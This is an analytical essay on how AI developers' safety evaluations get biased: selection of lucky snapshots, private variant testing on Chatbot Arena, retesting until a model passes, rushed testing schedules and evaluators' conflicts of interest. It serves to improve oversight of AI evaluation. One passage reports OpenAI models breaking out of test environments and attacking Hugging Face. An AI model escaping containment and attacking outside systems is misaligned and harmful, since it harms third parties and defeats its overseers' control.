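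Selecting a snapshot by its test score can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the developer selects for. If the developer deploys the snapshot with the fewest harmful answers, that snapshot will look safer than it is. If it tests several snapshots for a dangerous ability and reports the highest score, as Anthropic did with its automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, chance exaggerates the danger and the result is likely to be too cautious. An evaluator who knows only that the company reported the most extreme of several results can't tell whether it overstates or understates the danger.

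### What an independent reader of the scores would miss

A separate team with its own manager and no interest in the launch may well be better at resisting biased judgement. But if the company gives that team the same scores, the winner's 94.4 will still include 2.2 points of luck, and checking the arithmetic or the grading will not remove them. Even a fully independent team could therefore approve a model whose true level is probably below the bar.

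To correct for the selection, the team needs to know how many candidates the builders tested, how those candidates scored and roughly how large the measurement error is. A report that covers only the chosen model leaves all this out. An evaluator should therefore ask for the other candidates' scores too, though they may seem irrelevant to whether the chosen model is safe.

The scores of the rejected options can also be hard to find. A project might choose the best of five training methods, then the best of ten snapshots, then the best of several safety filters, with a different group making each choice. Each group may honestly report that it compared only a few options, but the results that reach the decision-maker can reflect luck from all three rounds.

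### Testing the winner again

A simple fix is to test the chosen candidate again and judge it by the new score. The error in the new score played no part in the selection, so it averages zero. In the example, the second score averages 92.2, which correctly suggests that the model misses the bar. The builders could run this test themselves if they did so honestly, because the new data removes the luck.

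A team that averages the old score with the new one to avoid wasting data keeps half the lucky error in the result. In the example, the average is (94.4 + 92.2) ÷ 2 = 93.3, so the model passes again. Repeating the test until the model passes is worse, because it selects for luck a second time.

A fresh test works only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If a candidate did well because the test happened to include questions that suited it, running the same questions again may produce the same inflated score, so the evaluators need new questions from the same field. A new set of automated prompts may take an afternoon, but another exercise with biologists can take weeks, and by then the builders may have a newer snapshot they would prefer to deploy.

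### Shrinking the estimate

When there is no time for another test, the team can adjust the score it has. Shrinkage means moving each estimate towards the group's average, by more when the measurement is noisier. The weight on the candidate's own score is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences, which in the example is 4 ÷ 8, or one half:

90 + ½ × (94.4 − 90) = 92.2

The adjusted estimate matches the winner's average true level. The team can also use it to work out how far a score must exceed the bar before they should believe it. A candidate would need to score 96 to have an expected true level of 93. A winner that scored 94.4 has only about a 28% chance of having a true level of 93 or above.

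In practice the team doesn't know how much the candidates truly differ. It can estimate this by testing one candidate several times to measure the error variance, then subtracting that from the variance of all the candidates' scores. With ten candidates the estimate will be rough. The team must also decide which group's average to shrink the winner's score towards. If nine candidates come from an old training method and the winner from a much better new one, shrinking towards the old method's average may understate how good the winner is. The team can avoid having to choose a group by giving the winner a fresh test.

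Shrinkage does not change the ranking when every score is equally reliable. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that it can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scored 95 on a quick test whose error had a standard deviation of 4, and another scored 94 on a long test whose error had a standard deviation of 1. With the same average and true spread as before, the first score shrinks to 91 and the second to 93.2, so the team should choose the second candidate despite its lower original score.

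Statisticians have long known about this cure. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that its author published a paper on the problem a year after Smith and Winkler's, and that it also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a general form of shrinkage. That paper received three citations in 20 years. Large technology companies now use newer methods. They run thousands of experiments on their websites and keep the changes that seem to work. Mudd and colleagues (2025) explain that using the same experiments to select changes and estimate their effects exaggerates those effects, and that the exaggeration grows with the noise and with the strictness of the cut-off for keeping a change. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage reduced this bias more than existing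 methods did in tests at Meta Platforms.

Experts often skip the correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions that *Management Science* had published over the past decade, and found that all but two estimated the benefit of their chosen policy with a method prone to this over-optimism. One common justification was that the underlying models were accurate and stable. The same journal published Smith and Winkler's article in 2006, so ignorance of statistics is not a very good explanation. An AI company's evaluators, working to a launch date, seem no more likely to make the correction unprompted.

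### Private contestants on a public ranking

In 2025, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, faced a dispute over this kind of selection. Its users type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests.

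Developers could also enter unreleased models under invented names, see how they scored and decide which one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this helped. They assembled records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These records left out the private entries, so between January and March 2025 the researchers also collected 5,864 contests from the website, asking each anonymous model who had made it.

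The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that read images. They identified each model's developer from its replies, which is not fully reliable. Meta was also preparing to launch Llama 4 during this period, so its count may not be typical. According to the conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

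Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena had its own reasons to defend it. Much of their dispute is about how to tell luck from real improvement.

#### How much of the gain was luck

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests several variants and publishes the best. Their main text reports that testing 20 variants raises the expected top score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. In the simulation, a weaker family of models could also outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer could test in private.

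In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator, LMArena, put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes up random error in the scores with real differences between the variants. The note argues that a benchmark is meant to find the variant that is really best.

The paper's appendix makes it possible to separate the two. With 3,000 votes, the error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model, any gain from picking the highest-scoring copy must be luck. That gain is at most about 18 points by the paper's formula. The exact expected maximum of 50 normal draws gives a gain of about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11, so the two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck alone.

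The appendix also considers variants whose true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. It estimates the gain from testing 50 of them at about 56 points and treats all of it as bias. An exact calculation gives about 47. Error makes up only 9% of the total variance, so by the formula for the expected shortfall, about 4 of those 47 points are luck. The other 43 are real, meaning that voters would go on preferring the chosen variant. LMArena was right about this part, since somebody who trusts the winner's score will be disappointed by only a few points.

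A rival that enters only one model loses the chance to pick its best variant, which can put it many more points behind than luck does. LMArena replied that any developer could enter several variants, capacity permitting, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The researchers found no private entries from university laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option.

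#### Two copies of one model

The researchers also tried it themselves in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operator that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to cause the optimizer's curse. A developer that published only the 1,069 and left out the 1,052 would report a score 17 points higher than an identical model received. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% margins, picking the higher of two identical copies' scores adds about 6 points on average, and most pairs would differ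 by less than this one did. One pair can't establish the size of the effect, but picking the higher score certainly biases the result upward.

#### Better at the ranking, or better in general

Even real gains may not carry over to other uses. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena contests. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Meta model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. On a general knowledge test, its score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it cannot show what would happen with human voters. Still, if a model has adapted to the tastes of one group of users, another round of votes from the same group will remove the effect of luck but will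 not expose the problem.

The flaw in Meta's Llama 4 entry was simpler: the original score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the ranking's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model had been customised to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking.

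#### What has changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a broader but less exact rule, introduced on 18 September 2025. Any model tested anonymously before its release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes". LMArena also keeps a public list of retired models, as the researchers had asked.

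The tag is a warning about luck, but the score may still include that luck. If Arena counts old and new votes equally, a score based on 3,000 private votes followed by 2,000 new ones keeps three fifths of the original lucky error. Using only the new votes would remove it. Arena can restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards.

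Arena's rules now also address the Llama 4 problem. Its policy dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking.

The researchers' main demands were that Arena publish every private score and limit how many variants a developer may test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants as capacity allows, sends them the results privately and lets them withdraw a variant early. Readers who see the winner's score therefore still can't find out how many other variants it beat.

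On 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on safety failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. If a developer used such an index to choose among variants of its own model, the winner would on average behave somewhat worse than its score indicated. A customer would need the losing variants' scores to estimate the size of the gap.

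## How control over the tests shapes their results

The optimizer's curse inflates the score of a chosen model even when nobody prefers one candidate over another. A team that wants a particular model deployed and also runs the tests can improve that model's results further without lying. Most choices in an evaluation have several defensible answers, and the team can pick the one that favors deployment each time.

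Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the parts of a study that a drug company can influence when it pays for the work: the question, design, conduct, analysis, selection of results to report and "spin" in the conclusions. An AI developer makes much the same choices when it evaluates its own models.

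### Choices that need no false statement

Whoever controls the tests decides which dangers they cover. A developer that tests only for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks can truthfully report no severe risk in those areas while other harms go untested. Williams and Scurrell criticise tests designed with adults in mind, which can miss cases like the voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. They also miss dependence on AI companions, which builds up over months and does not show in single answers. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that evaluations of social harms often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

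A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, which specialists call elicitation. Better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) can raise the score. When the test is for a dangerous ability, a team that wants to launch hopes for a low score and has little reason to keep trying to raise it. The team can then truthfully report that the model failed the task, even though a determined attacker might get it to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, including fine-tuning, but had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for its o3-mini model included a fine-tuned result for the earlier GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied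 that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

The team that sets the pass mark can also shape the result, especially if it sets the mark after seeing the scores. Anthropic set its mark for notable virology scores at 0.80, and its 5.1 model scored 0.81 on one task. If the mark had been 0.85, that score would have needed no comment. Results also depend on what a test counts. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, but it leaves a user in crisis without help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that scores can also change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged.

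Short time limits can make a model look safer than it is, because less obvious faults take slower tests to find. A manager who allows five days of testing instead of thirty makes some dangers much harder to find, even without telling anyone to ignore them.

Developers also choose what to report. Tests before safeguards show what a model could do for someone who gets round them, and tests after safeguards show whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers published only one kind. When they tested several models themselves, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky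 in a report on knowledge alone, while a report on refusals alone would have hidden how much o1 knew, which matters if somebody steals the model or strips out its safeguards. These models are now old, and the researchers had to estimate their knowledge from innocent-looking questions because they had no access to versions without safeguards.

### Testing until the model passes

Testers also decide when to stop testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluation before release as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. This is sensible if the fixes work, but if a fix does nothing, retesting gives the same model another chance to pass by luck.

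Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 10% of the time, and the errors in repeated tests are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A team that tests it up to five times and stops at the first pass has a 41% chance of getting a pass. If the team reports only the passing test, the report can be accurate even though it omits any earlier failures.

A rule fixed before the first test can prevent this. The table compares four rules, assuming that a safe model passes a single test 90% of the time.

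| Rule | Unsafe model gets through | Safe model gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 90% |
| Up to five tests, stopping at the first pass | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Five tests, with at least three passes | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Up to five tests with a stricter pass mark, stopping at the first pass | 10% | 99.8% |

Requiring three passes out of five makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single test does. The stricter mark keeps the right to retest, but an unsafe model has only a 2.1% chance of reaching it on each attempt, which brings its chance over five attempts back to 10%. (The 99.8% for safe models assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.)

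Retesting also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. If one candidate in five is unsafe, 2.7% of the models that pass a single test are unsafe, compared with 9.3% of those that pass under the stop-at-first-pass rule. An executive who doesn't know about the failed attempts would underestimate the chance that a passing model is unsafe by a factor of more than three.

The 41% is too high if the errors are not independent. When the team reuses questions, a model that failed once will probably fail again. Fresh questions are the right way to correct a winning score inflated by luck, but if a team retests until it gets a pass, they also make each retest a more independent chance of passing. A useful rule would therefore let the team start testing again after a real change to the model, but require it to record every earlier failure.

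### When one party tests and another approves

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask what happens when the party that gathers the evidence is not the one that approves the product. Their main example is a drug company and a regulator. Their model has a tester and an approver, whom they call the informer and the evaluator, and it works as follows:

1. Both start with the same belief about how likely the product is to be good.
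2. The tester pays for research. Every result is public and moves the shared belief up or down.
3. The tester gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains if it is good and loses if it is bad.
4. The tester can continue, give up or ask for approval. Approval is final.

Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of being safe, and the approver gains 1 by approving a safe model and loses 4 by approving an unsafe one. Approval becomes worthwhile once the chance of safety reaches 80%, where the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4).

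In the arrangement that favours the tester, it makes a single request for approval, which the approver must accept or refuse on the evidence so far. The tester stops as soon as the belief that the model is safe reaches 80%, since more research could lower it again. If research is free and delay causes no loss, every safe model gets approved and so does a quarter of the unsafe ones. The approver's gains and losses then cancel out exactly, so even though all the evidence is true and public, the approver is no better off than if it had refused every model without testing.

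If the approver can ask for more research, it will require a higher standard, partly because someone else pays for the research. A tester who expects this gives up sooner on models with poor early results, including some that are safe.

The approver does better by committing to a standard in advance. The best standard is usually above 80% but lower than the one the approver would otherwise demand. Lowering the standard slightly does the approver little harm and encourages the tester to continue after bad news, so both gain. The commitment also protects the approver from a tester who stops at a convenient moment, and the tester from an approver who would otherwise be tempted to demand more once the work was done.

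Henry and Ottaviani relate these arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies could sell a drug whenever they liked, and doctors and patients had to judge it for themselves. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. Regulators gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. The 1962 reforms, which followed the thalidomide disaster, moved regulation towards standards set before the research begins.

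In the model, giving the approver more power is not always better. When research is free and delay costs nothing, a standard fixed in advance prevents all errors. When research or delay is expensive enough, the tester-friendly arrangement produces the larger total benefit, because a demanding approver ignores the tester's costs and profits. That total counts only the two parties, so it is a poor guide to what is best for society if a disaster would mostly hurt people whom neither of them represents.

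The model also assumes that the approver gains nothing from approving a bad product. At AI companies, the executive who approves a deployment usually does gain. If the approver in the example also earned 2 from any launch, the required chance of safety would drop from 80% to 40%. The starting belief of 50% would already be enough, so the tester would not need to run any tests.

### Reporting only the best results

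Henry and Ottaviani assume that the approver sees every result. They note that their conclusions also hold if the tester keeps results private but can prove that the ones it discloses are real, provided the approver can see how long the research lasted. This condition isn't met when the tester reruns tests in secret.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, consider a tester who privately collects a number of results and must report a fixed, smaller number of them, so it reports the highest. They ask whether the approver learns more or less from these results than from the same number picked at random.

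Letting the tester choose which result to report can help the approver, provided the approver knows how many results the tester chose from. Candidates in the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, draw two subjects at random and speak on the one they prefer. The examiners know this and can expect more of each performance. Similarly, an approver who knows that a score is the best of five can raise the pass mark.

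Whether the approver is better informed depends on how the test errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, very large errors are rare, so the best of five results varies less from one set of five to the next than a single result varies from test to test. The best result is also higher than a typical one, but once the approver allows for this, it is a more precise measurement. This is why the stricter pass mark in the table lets through 99.8% of safe models, compared with 90% for a single test, while stopping the same share of unsafe ones.

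Other errors have a long upper tail, meaning that most are small but a few make the model look much better than it is. An automatic grader that occasionally gives full marks to a useless answer might produce errors like these. The best of five results is then often a fluke. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and the starting figures are the same, a pass mark strict enough to let through only 10% of unsafe models would let through only about 65% of safe ones. The approver would learn more from one result picked at random than from the best of five.

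None of this helps an approver who doesn't know that the result was selected as the best of five. That approver applies the ordinary pass mark, and 41% of unsafe models get through. Seeing all five results would be better still for an approver with time to read them. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a tester who may report any number of results should end up reporting them all, because a sensible approver assumes that missing results are bad. This holds only if the approver knows, or can work out, how many results exist, and readers of AI developers' safety reports seldom can.

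### Drug trials with an industry sponsor

The best-known evidence that a sponsor's interest affects results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, searched the literature up to 2015 and combined 75 papers. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Ratio, industry to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
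|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies found a product effective, about 64% of the industry studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have made those results look better, worse or no different. This limits the comparison with AI safety evaluations, which are mostly about harm.

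The review compared existing studies whose sponsors were not assigned at random, so the ratios cannot by themselves show that sponsorship caused the difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works, and those trials would then succeed more often even without bias. Companies may also bias the design by comparing their drug with a weak rival treatment. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support.

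Study quality, as usually measured, doesn't explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. An auditor who checked only whether each trial followed good procedure would probably have missed whatever caused the gap.

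Better drugs less easily explain the lower agreement between a study's results and its conclusions. A good drug should improve both together, and it gives the writers no reason to claim more than their data support. The finding of lower agreement rests on only six papers, but it fits the idea that a sponsor's interest affects how people describe results as well as what they find.

### Less time for testing at AI developers

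In 2024 OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week, having sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the Washington Post's account, in which three people said the safety team felt pressure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process."

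OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that it had completed all the tests on a compressed timetable, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". No one has shown that more time for testing would have changed the decision.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the time testers had to evaluate OpenAI's models had fallen from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automation. Automation can speed up tests that a computer runs and grades, but not work that biologists must do themselves. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier snapshots instead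 of the final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the snapshots were almost identical to the final models.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reports that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new methods, build software that lets the model use tools, or repeat tests that went wrong. All of that work helps to draw out a model's abilities, so a short test of a dangerous ability will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

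The European Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A longer period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results describe a different version.

A fixed end date also lets whoever sets it limit how much the evaluators find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a fixed period helps both sides plan but makes evaluators more likely to run out of time before they reach confident conclusions. It mentions a review that took six days instead of the two its planners had expected. If the review had been required to end after two days, the reviewers would have had to report on what they had read by then.

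A launch date can also affect precautions during the tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented this. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously, needs to improve its security practices faster and had slowed some development.

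### Developers' reports compared with outside studies

The largest comparison of developers' own evaluations with outside ones covers social harms such as bias, privacy and emissions, but not catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored each for detail, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough information to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

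Part of this gap comes from the method. An independent study usually entered the sample because it had evaluated one of these harms, while a developer's report scored zero for every harm it left out. The researchers scored how fully each source described its tests, not how good the tests were, so the scores show that developers publish little about these harms, but not that their results are wrong. Some of the researchers had also worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

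Changes over time at the same company are better evidence that interests matter. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had published such figures before, so they evidently knew how to produce them. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

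Outsiders can't fill all these gaps, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how it treated the people who labelled its data. For severe risks, readers often can't compare a developer's results with an outsider's. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that developers' system cards frequently mention outside evaluators without explaining what they did, and cites analyses suggesting that this reporting has worsened.

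## How a stake in the outcome biases judgement

People with a stake in the outcome can read all the evidence, try to be fair and still reach the conclusion that suits their side. The threat of punishment may deter an evaluator who knowingly omits or plays down a bad result, but it has little effect on one who believes the favourable reading.

### Two sides value the same company

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can put a partisan role aside when it pays them to. They divided 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller publicly stated what they thought it was worth, their agents endorsed or revised those figures, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

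The experimenters also asked each agent for a private valuation, which neither client would see, and told the agents to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3, so favouring the client could only cost the agent money. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

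The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. The table compares their estimates of how far their judgements had shifted with how far those judgements were from the experts'. It covers this experiment and a second one with another 112 people.

| Agents | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts | Shift the agents estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers', first experiment | $9.8m | −$4.2m | −$0.1m |
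| Sellers', first experiment | $17.6m | +$3.6m | +$0.9m |
| Buyers', second experiment | $11.3m | −$2.7m | −$0.6m |
| Sellers', second experiment | $16.5m | +$2.5m | +$1.1m |

(For the sellers' agents in the first experiment, the paper's text gives a distance of $2.9 million, which does not match the average it reports.)

In the first experiment, how agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some earned a fixed $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped for a reward that the client could choose to give them afterwards. In the second experiment, every agent earned $9, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Agents were also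 overconfident, as 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% of all agents were.

The researchers infer that the agents believed their biased figures, but a $3 reward may also have been too small to make anyone reconsider. The experiments didn't include people with no role, so we don't know what figures a neutral reader would have given. The two sides can still be compared with each other, because both had read the same pages.

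The effect was smaller among professionals. The researchers gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases and told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those "hired" by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those "hired" by the investor. These auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing.

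This suggests that a fixed salary is not enough to make an AI developer's evaluators neutral. Someone who has spent a month presenting a model's safety case to a committee is in much the same position as the sellers' agents. If asked afterwards for a frank private opinion, that person may answer sincerely but still too favourably.

### Why disclosing the conflict can make advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest because nobody has to change jobs. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that it can backfire. People who learn that an adviser has a conflict generally do not discount the advice enough. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also exaggerate more, partly because they feel the listener has had fair warning and partly because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

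Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only if the reader discounts the evaluator's claims by more than the evaluator's overstatement grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator overstates a model's safety by 10 points and the reader believes it all. After disclosure, the evaluator overstates by 16 points and the reader takes off 4. The reader's error has grown from 10 points to 12, even though the reader now knows about the conflict.

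Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Readers of a safety evaluation would not see such obvious signs if the evaluator honestly believed the model was safe.

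Seeing unbiased advice may help people correct for biased advice when a warning about the bias does not. In one of the experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. A system card already discloses that the company tested its own model, but readers could better judge how much to discount the company's result if an outsider's result on the same test appeared beside it.

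### Standing by a choice after it goes wrong

Escalation is the tendency to keep backing a project one chose after the evidence has turned against it. If a team chooses a model using noisy scores, the model can perform worse than expected even when the team was unbiased, and escalation affects how the team responds.

In controlled experiments, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to stop a failing new product, and found a strong bias towards carrying on. They also tested five remedies. Better information did not reduce the bias much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. The two most effective remedies were having them commit to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to stop or continue. The new decision-maker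 worked slightly better, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

The weak result for self-made rules is a concern for AI developers, whose safety frameworks consist largely of rules they wrote themselves. One plausible reason for the result is that people who believe in a project set a limit they don't expect to reach. A company can approximate a predetermined rule by having people outside the project write it, but the company is still setting its own limit. The experiments concerned failing products and lost money, so they are only indirect evidence about safety decisions.

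Banks provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because a manager who approved a loan must later decide whether to admit that it has gone bad. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted how much a bank set aside for loan losses. New executives may have been more willing to recognise their predecessors' mistakes, but banks in trouble may also replace their executives more often, so the link with turnover does not by itself show that a stake in the loans biased judgement.

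### Loan officers who expected a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a study of a multinational bank in Argentina, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It examined 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. (These figures come from the working paper; the version published in 2010 has the same main finding.) Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. A poor rating could therefore be an admission that the officer had managed the loan badly.

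The bank recommended moving each firm to a new loan officer after three years. The chance of a change stayed below 5% a month for the first two and a half years, but a pairing that reached 34 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Because the timing depended on when the pairing began and not on how the firm was doing, the researchers could separate the effect of an upcoming change of officer from the effect of the firm being in trouble.

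They measured how well the ratings predicted default, allowing for the ratings that other banks gave the same firms at the same time.

| Point in the relationship | Extra chance of default for a firm rated 2, compared with one rated 1 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 percentage points |
| End of the second year | None |
| End of the third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, a rating of 2 was no more of a warning sign than a rating of 1. A year later, when a successor was about to review the same firms, the ratings had become informative again. They also improved among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause the improvement. A second rating, calculated by computer from verifiable data such as financial statements, did not show this pattern.

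The officers' careers help to explain this. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. A new officer who downgraded a firm in the first six months suffered no such damage.

These figures imply that if exposure damages an officer's reputation four times as much as confession, an officer who cares only about reputation would hide bad news when the chance of exposure is below 25%. If exposure is twice as damaging, the threshold is 50%. Early in a relationship, the chance of a handover in any three months is under 15%, so the officer would hide the problem in either case. Near the end of the third year, the chance is 58%. The officer would then confess if the successor had at least a 43% chance of spotting the problem (0.25 ÷ 0.58),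 or 86% if exposure is only twice as damaging.

Much of this looks like concealment rather than the sincere bias found in the valuation experiments. The officers evidently had the information already, since their ratings improved when honesty became safer. This is encouraging for anyone designing a review, because people respond to the prospect of a second reader even when their pay and beliefs stay the same. That prospect may have less effect on an evaluator who sincerely believes the model is fine.

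Rotation also has drawbacks. The successor lacks the first officer's knowledge of the firm. According to *Costs of Job Rotation*, a later study of loan officers, when information is hard to verify, a bank cannot tell which officer to blame, so both may work less hard. Much of what an evaluator learns about a model is also hard to verify.

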